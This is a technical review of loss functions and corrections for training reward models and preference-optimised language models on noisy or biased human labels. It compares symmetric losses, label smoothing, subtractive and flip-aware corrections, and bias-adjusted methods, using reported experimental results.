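Their next theorem, that minimising any calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward, is false for the logistic loss, as the example of A and B showed. For a finite set of responses, it holds for the ramp and sigmoid losses if annotators compare every pair and most labels on each pair are correct, because spreading out the true rewards brings the expected loss on every pair to its minimum or as close as desired. It does not hold for the unhinged loss with bounded rewards, as the example with rewards of 0, 1, 5 and 6 shows.

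Another drawback of training a policy this way is that the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows on any pair with a majority, so the optimal policy never produces the less popular response. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the base model, so in practice training has to be kept short to prevent it from drifting too far.

### SymPO in experiments

For the digit experiment described earlier, Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models, not policies, for 100 epochs. Accuracy with each of the five losses, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

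| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the ramp and sigmoid losses beat the logistic loss by 12.5 and 10.5 points, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.6 points for these losses. They also did slightly better than the logistic loss when no flips were added. The labels came from a Bradley-Terry model, so about 9% of them favoured the smaller digit before any flipping.

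This advantage probably comes from slower memorisation, not from the guarantee for symmetric losses. Training for 100 passes over the same 10,000 pairs encourages the model to memorise their labels, and a loss that responds weakly to labels contradicting the model's predictions slows this down. Stopping the logistic model's training early might have closed much of the gap, but Nishimori and colleagues did not test this. Symmetric losses also do not remove sampling error. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, so a large drop in accuracy is unsurprising.

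The second experiment used a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Nishimori and colleagues trained it for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether its responses were more helpful than reference responses. These are the win rates:

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
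|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The gaps are much smaller here. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 2.5 points and the ramp loss leads it by only 0.1. The sigmoid loss already led by 1.3 points before any flips, so the added noise accounts for 1.2 points of its lead. On UltraFeedback, its lead grows from 3.0 to 5.2 points. Part of the initial lead may come from wrong labels already in the datasets, and part may be unrelated to noise, since every method used the same learning rate and β.

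The differences between methods are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest. Nishimori and colleagues generated responses with ten random seeds but do not report repeating the training. Retraining could shift the win rates more than resampling the responses would. They also did not train a separate reward model on language, so the experiment does not show whether a symmetric loss would make such a model more accurate.

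One pass over the data leaves little time for memorisation, which may be why the choice of loss mattered less than in the digit experiment. Most reward models train for a single epoch, so the small gaps between losses here are probably a better guide for them than the larger gaps in the digit experiment.

### Whether class-conditional noise reduces to symmetric noise

Nishimori and colleagues also state that symmetric losses protect against class-conditional noise. The three-line derivation still works with the flip rates ρ₁ and ρ₂ defined earlier, but noise now multiplies the clean loss by 1 − 2ρ₁ when the first response is better and by 1 − 2ρ₂ when the second is.

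Unequal weights can change which model is best. For the earlier annotator, with error rates of 4% and 20%, the weights are 0.92 and 0.60. If response A always appears first and 45% of careful judgements favour it, a model trained with a symmetric loss on clean labels ranks B higher. Trained on this annotator's labels, it ranks A higher, because 0.45 × 0.92 = 0.41 exceeds 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33. This contradicts their proposition that a symmetric loss ranks any two reward models in the same order on clean and noisy labels.

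In their proof, they swap the responses in a random half of the labelled pairs and then wrongly apply the result for symmetric noise. That result requires the same flip rate for every pair, but the swap evens out only the average flip rate, as explained earlier.

A plot in the paper shows that the loss is the same before and after the swap. This confirms that the swap is harmless but does not test the equivalence with symmetric noise.

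The unequal weights are harmless if the correct label for every pair is certain and the model can order all pairs correctly by a wide margin, because the same model is then best for both classes. Neither condition is realistic for preferences.

Random display order solves the problem for position bias but, as noted earlier, not for a bias towards one model's responses. The paper's own example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. If the GPT-4 response always comes first, ρ₂ is 1 and the weight on the pairs where GPT-3.5 did better is −1, so training pushes those pairs towards the wrong order. This example also falls outside the proposition, which assumes that both flip rates are below one half. (Symmetric losses offer no protection when most labels on a pair are wrong.)

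*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* makes a narrower claim, which is correct. Under class-conditional noise, a symmetric loss keeps the same minimiser if training gives the two recorded classes equal total weight and the aim is to minimise the average of their error rates. If the better response appears more often in one position, that aim differs from minimising the share of misordered pairs. The abstract of the later version of the SymPO paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, still says that developers can treat asymmetric noise as symmetric.

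### ROPO and other blended losses

Some researchers combine a symmetric loss with one that is easier to train. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds the sigmoid loss to DPO's logistic loss and, in its main experiments, gives the sigmoid loss 14 times the weight. At a margin of −5, the gradient of the combined loss is about a quarter as large as at zero, so training can still slowly correct a model's confident mistake. The combined loss is not symmetric, because the logistic loss is not. Liang and colleagues keep the logistic loss because it leads to less extreme preference probabilities, which they think could avoid discrimination against minorities.

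ROPO is also a data-cleaning procedure. After a round of training, it discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the discarded prompts, treats them as worse than the original responses, and adds the resulting pairs with the lowest loss to the data. To separate these steps, Liang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older model:

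| Training | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Blended loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Blended loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full procedure | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the blended loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds only 1.7, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method. Without added flips, the blended loss alone scores slightly below DPO, but this comparison is weak because the DPO figure comes from an earlier model that another team trained.

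The full procedure has a much larger lead on a dataset of summaries, with a win rate of 75.8% against 49.6% for DPO at 40% flips. But it already leads by 16 points without added flips, so most of the gap isn't due to them. At 20% flips, the lead also grew with more epochs, as DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%.

Nishimori and colleagues tested ROPO's loss without the cleaning steps. On HH-RLHF it won 86.3% of comparisons without added flips and 81.2% with 40% flips, both times within a point of the plain sigmoid loss. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, it was 2.3 points behind the sigmoid loss. These results give little reason to prefer the blend. The later version of *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full method also beats its competitors under four more practical kinds of noise.

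A blend of two symmetric losses is also symmetric. Lemire Paquin and colleagues mix the unhinged loss with the mean absolute error to get α-MAE. For a pair of responses, their formula reduces to −(1 − α)z/2 + 2α/(1 + e^z), where α is the weight on the mean absolute error. For α between 0 and 1, the gradient never vanishes, so correct labels can still correct confident mistakes. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, α-MAE reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for cross-entropy and 7.3% for the mean absolute error alone. On clean labels, it was about three points behind cross-entropy. These results are for images, and the paper includes no tests on preferences.

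Networks can eventually memorise wrong labels even when trained with a loss designed for noisy labels. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, trained image classifiers with two existing losses of this kind. Accuracy rose quickly, but under several kinds of noise it later stalled or fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. A developer who switches to a sigmoid or blended loss therefore still needs carefully labelled held-out pairs to decide when to stop training.

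## Correcting the logistic loss for a known flip rate

Symmetric losses work without an estimate of the flip rate, but they don't preserve the strength of each preference. A developer who has measured the flip rate, for instance with expert labels, can preserve it by adjusting the logistic loss. The usual candidates are label smoothing, subtractive correction and the flip-aware likelihood. They are easy to confuse because each has one setting between 0 and ½, but label smoothing does not correct for flips.

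Each of them starts from the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin under the recorded label. The derivations below use the identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − s and the opposite label a weight of s:

(1 − s)ℓ(z) + sℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + sz.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the DPO version to Mitchell (2023), who called it conservative DPO, or cDPO. The term sz grows with the margin, so the loss is lowest at z = log((1 − s)/s), which is 2.20 for s = 0.1. Once a network has memorised a label, raising the margin past this point increases the loss, whereas it would still reduce the logistic loss.

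However, capping margins does not undo flips. The formula above equals the average logistic loss after flipping each label with probability s, so smoothing noisy labels has the same effect on the expected loss as flipping them again. If p is 0.8 and the flip rate is 10%, q is 0.74, and smoothing with s = 0.1 lowers the learned probability further, to 0.69. Even on clean labels, smoothing with s = 0.1 gives the same rewards as a 10% flip rate, so it would rank B above A in the earlier example with responses Z, M, B and A.

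### Subtractive correction

Subtractive correction removes the contribution that flipped labels make on average:

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) − ρℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ρ) = ℓ(z) − ρz / (1 − 2ρ).

Substituting ℓ(z) + z for ℓ(−z) gives the right-hand side. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proposed this correction for classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO under the name rDPO and noted that it works equally well for a separate reward model.

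Smoothing adds a multiple of z to the logistic loss and subtractive correction takes one away, so they have opposite effects on the learned reward differences. However, the documentation for TRL, a library for training language models, has linked the same setting, "label_smoothing", to both methods. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described it as the way to switch on cDPO, which uses smoothing. The current page, *DPO Trainer*, describes no cDPO option and defines the setting as the flip probability for rDPO, which uses subtractive correction, with 0.1 as a typical value. A developer who reuses an old configuration should check which loss it selects.

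To see why the correction works, let z be the margin under the correct label and write c for ρ/(1 − 2ρ). Averaging over flips gives

(1 − ρ)[ℓ(z) − cz] + ρ[ℓ(−z) + cz] = ℓ(z) + ρz − (1 − 2ρ)cz = ℓ(z).

The corrected loss is therefore *unbiased*, meaning its expected value on noisy labels equals the original loss on clean ones. With unlimited data, it recovers p = 0.8 from q = 0.74 and ranks A above B. It is also convex, since subtracting a straight line does not change the curvature. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the correction keeps any convex loss convex if it has the same curvature for both labels. The squared loss meets this condition, but the hinge loss does not.

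The corrected loss matches the clean loss on average, but it varies widely from label to label. On a pair with a true margin of 4, the logistic loss on a clean label is 0.018. At a 10% flip rate, the corrected loss is −0.48 if the label is correct and 4.52 if it is wrong, and these values average out to 0.018 only over many labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for rDPO that grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ), so the data needed grows with the square of that factor, as in the earlier table of data requirements.

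The more serious problem is that the corrected loss has no lower bound. At a margin of 10, the slope of the logistic loss has a magnitude of only 0.00005, while that of the corrected loss with a flip rate of ρ = 10% is still 0.125. When a pair has several labels, the loss has a minimum only if each response wins more than a share ρ of them. Most pairs in preference data have only one label, so they can't meet this condition. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins, including those on wrong labels.

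Natarajan and colleagues also allow the flip rate to depend on the correct label, which helps with position bias in data that a developer has already collected. For the earlier annotator, with error rates of 4% and 20%, their simplest remedy weights labels for "first" by 0.42 and labels for "second" by 0.58. For a model that can fit each pair separately, this moves the threshold for preferring the first response back to p = 0.5. Unlike subtraction, it never makes the loss negative. It corrects the order of the two responses but not the predicted probabilities, and it requires a record of which response the annotator saw first.

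Chowdhury and colleagues tested subtractive correction by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels. They trained some policies directly with DPO and others with a separate reward model and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the average rewards, on a scale where 0.99 was the best result:

| Training method | Clean labels, logistic | 40% flips, logistic | 40% flips, smoothing | 40% flips, subtractive |
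|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Subtractive correction did best in both rows. Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model, perhaps by limiting memorisation.

It is less clear that unbiasedness explains why the correction works. With ρ = 0.4, the corrected loss is ℓ(z) − 2z, whose slope always lies between −3 and −2. Because its slope varies so little, it behaves much like the unhinged loss, which resists random flips for a different reason. The task is also simple, since there is only one attribute to learn and the researchers chose pairs with a clear winner.

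### The flip-aware likelihood

Another option is to leave the log loss alone and correct the prediction. If the reward model assigns a probability of σ(z) to the recorded preference, and annotators flip labels at rate ρ, the probability of seeing that label is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(z). The loss is then

−log(ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(z)).

Researchers who study noisy labels call this *forward correction* and the subtractive method *backward correction*. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* credits the forward method to a 2017 paper by Patrini and colleagues.

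Christiano and colleagues used the same idea in their 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5% because a random answer is right half the time.

The flip-aware likelihood is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals q. The formula for q then gives σ(d) = p, the preference before flips. With unlimited data, this loss fixes both failures described earlier by recovering the true rewards of Z, M, B and A, and the true weights in the linear example with uncertain preferences.

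This loss is biased, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, because its expected value on noisy labels differs from the clean logistic loss. The bias does no harm, since the minimum is still in the right place. Smoothing is also biased, and its bias does move the minimum. Their film-review experiment did not include the flip-aware likelihood, so it does not show which correction works better.

The correction sacrifices convexity. At a 10% flip rate, the loss stays between 0.11 and 2.30 however large the margin becomes, so it cannot be convex. The theorem by Zhou and colleagues shows that preference optimisation does not require convexity. That theorem alone does not guarantee that a loss recovers probabilities, but the flip-aware likelihood recovers them because its predicted probabilities for the two possible labels sum to one.

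Zhou and colleagues point out that their theorem still excludes losses that fall and then rise again. This rules out the squared loss and label smoothing, whose loss rises beyond a margin of 2.20 when s is 0.1. They argue that such losses may cause problems in training. In their experiment, which they call a toy, a new loss won 44.6%, 54.5% or 53.0% of comparisons with the exponential loss, depending on a parameter. The theorem widens the choice of losses, but there is little evidence yet that the additional ones train better models.

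Giving up convexity matters little for a neural network, which has no guarantee of reaching a global minimum anyway. It matters more for a linear head on a frozen language model, which has that guarantee with the logistic and subtractive losses.

### The pull of a single wrong label

Suppose a response is certainly better than another, the reward model already favours it by 4, and annotators flip 10% of labels. A wrong label on this pair has a margin of −4 and a correct one has a margin of 4. The table shows how hard each label pulls the margin in its own direction. The last column is the average pull towards the correct order, with nine correct labels for each wrong one. (Smoothing uses s = 0.1.)

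| Loss | Wrong label | Correct label | Average pull towards the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.018 | −0.082 |
| Label smoothing | 0.88 | −0.082 | −0.162 |
| Subtractive | 1.11 | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| Flip-aware | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Subtractive correction is the only one whose average matches the 0.018 that the logistic loss would give on clean labels. But a wrong label has more influence under this loss than under any other in the table. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves the model more strongly in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, and they rely on correct labels to outweigh this. Unbiasedness is therefore a different goal from limiting the influence of each wrong label. Unbiasedness matters most when there are enough labels to average out the errors, while limiting influence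 matters most when a network could memorise individual labels.

The averages for the logistic loss and smoothing are negative because a margin of 4 is above the levels where the margin settles, 2.20 for the logistic loss and 1.52 for smoothing.

The flip-aware pull has a simple interpretation, which follows from a gradient formula in Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*. At a margin of −4, the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 1.8%. By Bayes' rule, a label that is right 90% of the time raises this to 14.2%. The pull is the difference, 12.4 percentage points. The logistic loss treats the label as certain, so its pull is the difference between 100% and 1.8%. (*RE-PO* also infers the probability that each label is correct, with an expectation-maximisation algorithm.)

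A weak pull is also a drawback when the model is confident and wrong, because a correct label then has the same margin of −4 and the same pull of 0.12. This is still about seven times the pull of the sigmoid loss, so the flip-aware likelihood is less likely than the sigmoid loss to leave a confident mistake uncorrected. At a 10% flip rate, its pull is strongest at a margin of about −1.1, where it reaches 0.5. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares the gradients of DPO, cDPO, rDPO and the flip-aware loss, but lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair.

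### Estimating the flip rate

The most direct way to estimate ρ is to have experts relabel a random sample and then correct for the experts' own errors, as described earlier. Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. instead choose ρ by cross-validation, training with several values and comparing the results on held-out data.

The subtractive loss is an unsuitable score for this comparison, because a larger assumed ρ subtracts a larger multiple of the margin. If the average margin on held-out pairs is positive, as it should be, this lowers the score whether or not the estimate of ρ is right. The flip-aware likelihood is a fairer score, because it measures how well the model predicts the labels that annotators recorded.

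Even so, estimating ρ from the labels requires an assumption about how preferences on different pairs are related. A single pair gives evidence only about q. In the example with three links between four responses, a range of flip rates fits the data perfectly. Adding direct comparisons of A and B closes a loop, and the Bradley-Terry model can then fit all four probabilities exactly only if ρ is right. In real data, anything else that violates the Bradley-Terry model, such as differences in taste, could distort the estimate.

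If the developer assumes a flip rate of r, both corrections fit a single pair with

σ(d) = (q − r) / (1 − 2r).

With a true flip rate of 10%, this gives the following probabilities:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned when p = 0.8 | Learned when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 0.84 | 1 (no finite difference) |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1 (no finite difference) |

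Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while overestimating it exaggerates preferences and distorts the strongest ones most. Once r exceeds 1 − q, both losses push the reward difference towards infinity. The flip-aware loss levels off as the difference grows, but the subtractive loss keeps falling at a steady rate. If the estimate is uncertain, assuming a somewhat lower flip rate is safer. *DPO-PRO* handles uncertainty about the preferences differently, by penalizing overconfident predictions where the preference signal is weak.

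Correcting the ranking of A and B can require a very precise estimate of the flip rate. With only the three original links and a true flip rate of 10%, the assumed rate has to be between about 9.9% and 10.1%. Below this range B still ranks above A, and above it A's reward has no finite value. No realistic estimate is that precise, so a few direct comparisons of good responses are a better remedy for this problem than a correction.

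Rough estimates can still be useful in other settings. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) estimated how often existing reward models wrongly accept or reject an answer, and corrected for these errors while training a policy. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code, compared with using the same reward models without correction. A program can check the answers to these tasks, which makes the flip rates much easier to estimate than for human preferences.

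### Why an exact correction can still fail

The forward method can give disappointing results even when the flip probabilities are known exactly, although a poor noise estimate is a common explanation for such results. Feng and colleagues gave the method the true flip probabilities and trained image classifiers without any of the usual additional techniques. Accuracy rose to a peak and then fell back to that of a network trained without correction.

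Memorisation explains the fall. The flip-aware loss on one label keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so the best fit to a single label is to predict it with certainty, even if the label is wrong. The correction helps only when the model has to fit many labels with one prediction. Once a network can fit each label separately, the corrected and uncorrected losses lead to the same predictions under symmetric noise. Feng and colleagues left subtractive correction out of their main analysis because it is unbounded below and prone to collapse.

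They also prove that random flips reduce the information in each label, which no correction can restore. For preferences, this loss is greatest when one response is much better than the other. With the flip-aware likelihood and a 10% flip rate, estimating a reward difference to a given precision takes the following multiples of the clean data:

| True reward difference | Labels needed relative to no flips |
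|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 4 times |
| 6 | 58 times |

A correction can therefore make large reward differences right on average and still leave them very uncertain.

Feng and colleagues then tried to keep the network near its early peak. They trained a linear classifier on a frozen pretrained network and added *mixup*, which blends pairs of training examples. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, under symmetric noise:

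| Method | 50% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.4% | 62.9% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| Mixup alone | 87.1% | 71.6% |
| Frozen network, mixup and forward correction | 87.3% | 85.6% |

At 50% noise, mixup alone accounts for almost all of the gain. At 80%, the combination does much better, but some of that is probably due to the pretrained network. In a separate comparison on frozen features, which isolates the effect of the correction, the correction clearly improved accuracy at high noise rates and more steadily improved the match between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy.

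These experiments used images, and none of these papers repeated them with reward models. Reward models are usually trained from a pretrained language model in one pass over the data, which should avoid much of the later decline. A linear head on a frozen language model is closest to the setting in which the correction helped, although its features may be too few to fit the preferences.

Repeated labels also help. As Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from one to ten, the corrected model's accuracy approached that of a model trained only on the correct labels. This is a reason for developers who plan to use a flip-aware loss to spend part of their annotation budget on several independent labels per pair.

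## What a loss can and cannot do about systematic mistakes

Several labels per pair help only if annotators make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of annotators share a misconception that makes them choose the worse response in a pair. More labels then make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference, because a single label is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 25 labels 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels 98% of the time.

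### Why labels alone cannot reveal a shared bias

If 60% of labels favour a long response over a short one, there are at least two possible explanations. Every careful annotator might prefer the short response, in which case 60% of the labels are wrong. Or 60% of careful annotators might prefer the long response, in which case none of the labels are wrong. Both explanations give the same q, so for any prediction the reward model makes, the expected value of every loss is the same under both. Changing the loss or collecting more labels of the same kind therefore can't show which explanation is right.

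Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for many pairs and annotators. In their model, annotator k prefers the first response with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, δ is 1 for a response with some attribute, such as being long, and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is how strongly the annotator favours that attribute. Adding a constant to the reward of every long response and subtracting it from every θₖ changes none of these probabilities. If annotators judge enough pairs in common, the labels show how biased they are relative to each other, but never how biased they are on average.

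*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result for people who learn by trial and error. To an observer who sees only actions, someone who misperceives rewards can look exactly like an unbiased person whose options have different rewards.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the most general version of this problem. It models behaviour as the output of a "planner", which contains all of a person's rationality and biases, applied to a reward. With a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For example, the same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wants to do what they do or a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite.

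Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these two absurd explanations are among the simplest, so choosing the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Both take little more space to describe than the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human biases takes much more. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions that observation cannot supply. For preference data, one such assumption is that experts who have checked the facts are right more often than annotators who have not.

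### Flip rates that vary but stay below one half

Errors that depend on the pair are much less harmful if most labels on every pair are still correct. With a flip rate of ρ(x) on pair x, the earlier formula becomes q − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))(p − ½), so a flip rate below one half never changes which response is more probable. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that any algorithm whose classification accuracy on such noisy labels approaches the best possible as the data grows also approaches the best possible accuracy on clean labels. It proves a similar result for ranking under a broad class of noise that also depends on the correct label.

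However, the logistic loss isn't always consistent for a reward model, because the model must give each response a single reward. This is why the loss failed in the example with responses Z, M, B and A.

For a symmetric loss φ, the expected loss on a pair whose correct label is certain is (1 − 2ρ(x))φ(z) + ρ(x)K. The noise therefore changes only the weight of each pair. As with class-conditional noise, this reweighting is harmless for the ramp and sigmoid losses if the model can order every pair correctly by a wide margin.

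If no available model can order every pair correctly, label noise can change which pairs the trained model gets wrong. Under a symmetric loss, noise multiplies each pair's weight by one minus twice its flip rate. Suppose a model must misorder one of two groups of pairs, one with 55% of the pairs and a 30% flip rate, the other with 45% and a 5% flip rate. On clean labels, the loss favours ordering the larger group correctly. On noisy labels it favours the smaller group, because 0.45 × 0.90 exceeds 0.55 × 0.40. When annotators err mostly on close pairs, a model that is too simple to order every pair correctly will therefore tend to misorder the close ones first.

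The logistic loss can be less sensitive to errors on close pairs than to random flips. In a worked example (not a published result), annotators flip 25% of labels when two responses are almost equally good, 15% when the true reward difference is 3, and 3% when it is 7. With suitable rates in between, q is exactly σ(t/2) for a true difference of t. The labels then fit a Bradley-Terry model with every reward halved, and the logistic loss ranks Z, M, B and A correctly. The average flip rate on the three compared pairs is 10.9%, slightly more than the 10% of random flips that put B above A. The random flips did more damage because they flipped 10% of the labels on the clearest comparison, instead of 3%.

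### What happens when most labels are wrong

Return to the pair on which 60% of labels favour the worse response, and suppose that every careful annotator would choose the better one. With unlimited labels and a model that can fit the pair separately, each loss gives the worse response the following lead:

| Loss | Lead of the worse response |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Logistic | 0.41 |
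| Flip-aware or subtractive, ρ = 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Hinge | 1 |
| Ramp | 1 or more |
| Unhinged or sigmoid | The largest margin allowed |

A model trained with any loss in the table learns the mistake, but how strongly depends on the loss. The logistic loss reproduces it, with a predicted probability of 0.6 for the worse response. The flip-aware likelihood exaggerates it slightly, because it treats some labels as random flips and gives the minority labels, which here are the correct ones, a higher probability of being flips. At the minimum of this loss, that probability is 16% for each correct label and 6% for each wrong one.

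Symmetric losses amplify the mistake most, because the best bounded score depends only on which label has the majority, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proves for the unhinged loss. This helps against random flips, but here it discards the correct 40% of labels. With the logistic loss, the lead is only 0.41, so a developer can at least see that the labels conflict.

The flip-aware likelihood would give the right answer if the developer knew that the flip rate on this pair was 60%. But the developer does not know which labels are wrong, and changing the loss curve cannot provide that information.

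A reward model can also avoid the mistake if it cannot distinguish the cases where annotators make it. If a misconception affects only a rare topic, a simple model may apply what it learned from correct labels on other topics. But many shared biases concern features that a network can easily detect, such as length. The model learns such a bias from pairs whose responses differ in that feature. For agreement with the user, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds.

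### Telling the model which bias to remove

Ferrara and colleagues turn their model of biased annotators into a training method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO). The developer names an attribute, and training fits the biases θₖ alongside the policy. A choice affects the policy less when the annotator's bias could explain it, and more when it goes against that bias. If annotator identities are unavailable, one shared bias parameter is enough. The same term can be added to an ordinary reward model's loss.

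Since the labels do not determine the average bias, the developer has to set it by convention. By default, training starts with the bias parameters at zero and the policy equal to the base model's. In the experiments, the shared preference for the attribute then went mostly into the bias parameters, so the policy stayed close to the base model's rate of using the attribute. The developer can instead set a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the labels do not determine.

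One test of BA-DPO used responses signed with first names that signalled gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators favoured some names, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds for each attribute. Ordinary DPO raised the smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO kept it at about 0.55. Across both attributes and two models, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift. A method designed for disagreement between groups of annotators removed only 4 to 18%, because it does not correct a bias that every group shares.

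These annotators followed the same equation that BA-DPO fits, so this was a favourable test. Results with real people are more modest. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 identified annotators, DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows how much it should have removed, because longer answers are sometimes better.

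The method also does not correct undeclared biases. Correcting one bias can make another worse. A separate method that penalises length, used at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but increased the use of Markdown formatting above DPO's level.

### Estimating which annotators are wrong

Some systematic errors come from particular people, such as the inverted annotators described earlier. The Crowd-BT model, published in 2013, can find these people and reverse their labels automatically. As Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe it, the probability that annotator k prefers response i to response j is

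cₖσ(d) + (1 − cₖ)σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores and cₖ is the probability that the annotator reports the correct preference. This is the flip-aware likelihood with a separate flip rate, 1 − cₖ, for each person. When cₖ falls below one half, the model treats that person's labels as evidence for the opposite choice.

Hosseini and colleagues use the alternative form σ(αₖd), where αₖ is a trust value that can be negative. In this form, a less reliable annotator makes more errors on close pairs than on clear ones, as in the earlier example where q was σ(t/2). Their method learns the trust values and a neural reward model together and doesn't need several people to label the same pair.

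Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The labels therefore cannot show whether the reward or its exact opposite is correct. To choose between them, Hosseini and colleagues start all the rewards at zero and give everyone equal trust, so that the first training step works like a majority vote. With simulated experts, the method found the correct direction in this share of 200 runs:

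| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Large random starting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

In another test with every possible mixture of ten experts, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. A few trusted expert labels would be a safer way to determine the direction, especially if the developer suspects that many annotators misread the same instruction.

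Reliability scores do not correct for shared misconceptions, because a single score per annotator cannot represent someone who is reliable except on one topic. Suppose 60% of annotators share a misconception that affects a tenth of the pairs, and everyone labels the other, clear-cut pairs correctly. The Crowd-BT likelihood is then highest when it treats every annotator as fully reliable, and the worse response keeps its lead of 0.41 on the affected pairs.

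### Estimating which labels are wrong

*RE-PO* estimates how reliable each annotator and each label is using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current model and the annotator's estimated reliability to compute the probability that each label is correct. Then it trains the model on each label weighted by that probability, and on the opposite label with the remaining weight. The average probability across an annotator's labels becomes the new estimate of that annotator's reliability.

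The 60% pair shows how this can go wrong. If the estimated reliability starts at 90% and the model fits the labels as well as it can, the wrong labels get a 94% probability of being correct and the correct ones get 84%. Their weighted average is 90%, so the estimate never changes. The same happens with any starting value above 60%. *RE-PO* proves that its estimates converge to the annotators' true reliability, but only if the model already predicts the clean preferences perfectly.

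On MultiPref, the method raised the length-controlled win rate (an AI judge's score, adjusted for answer length) from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another. The result is promising, but it doesn't show whether the labels it down-weighted were systematic mistakes, random slips or minority tastes. The method can also be sensitive to its settings. In another experiment, without annotator identities, it improved on DPO by 7.0 points when the reliability estimate started at 90%, but by only 2.4 to 2.9 points with the other three starting values tested.

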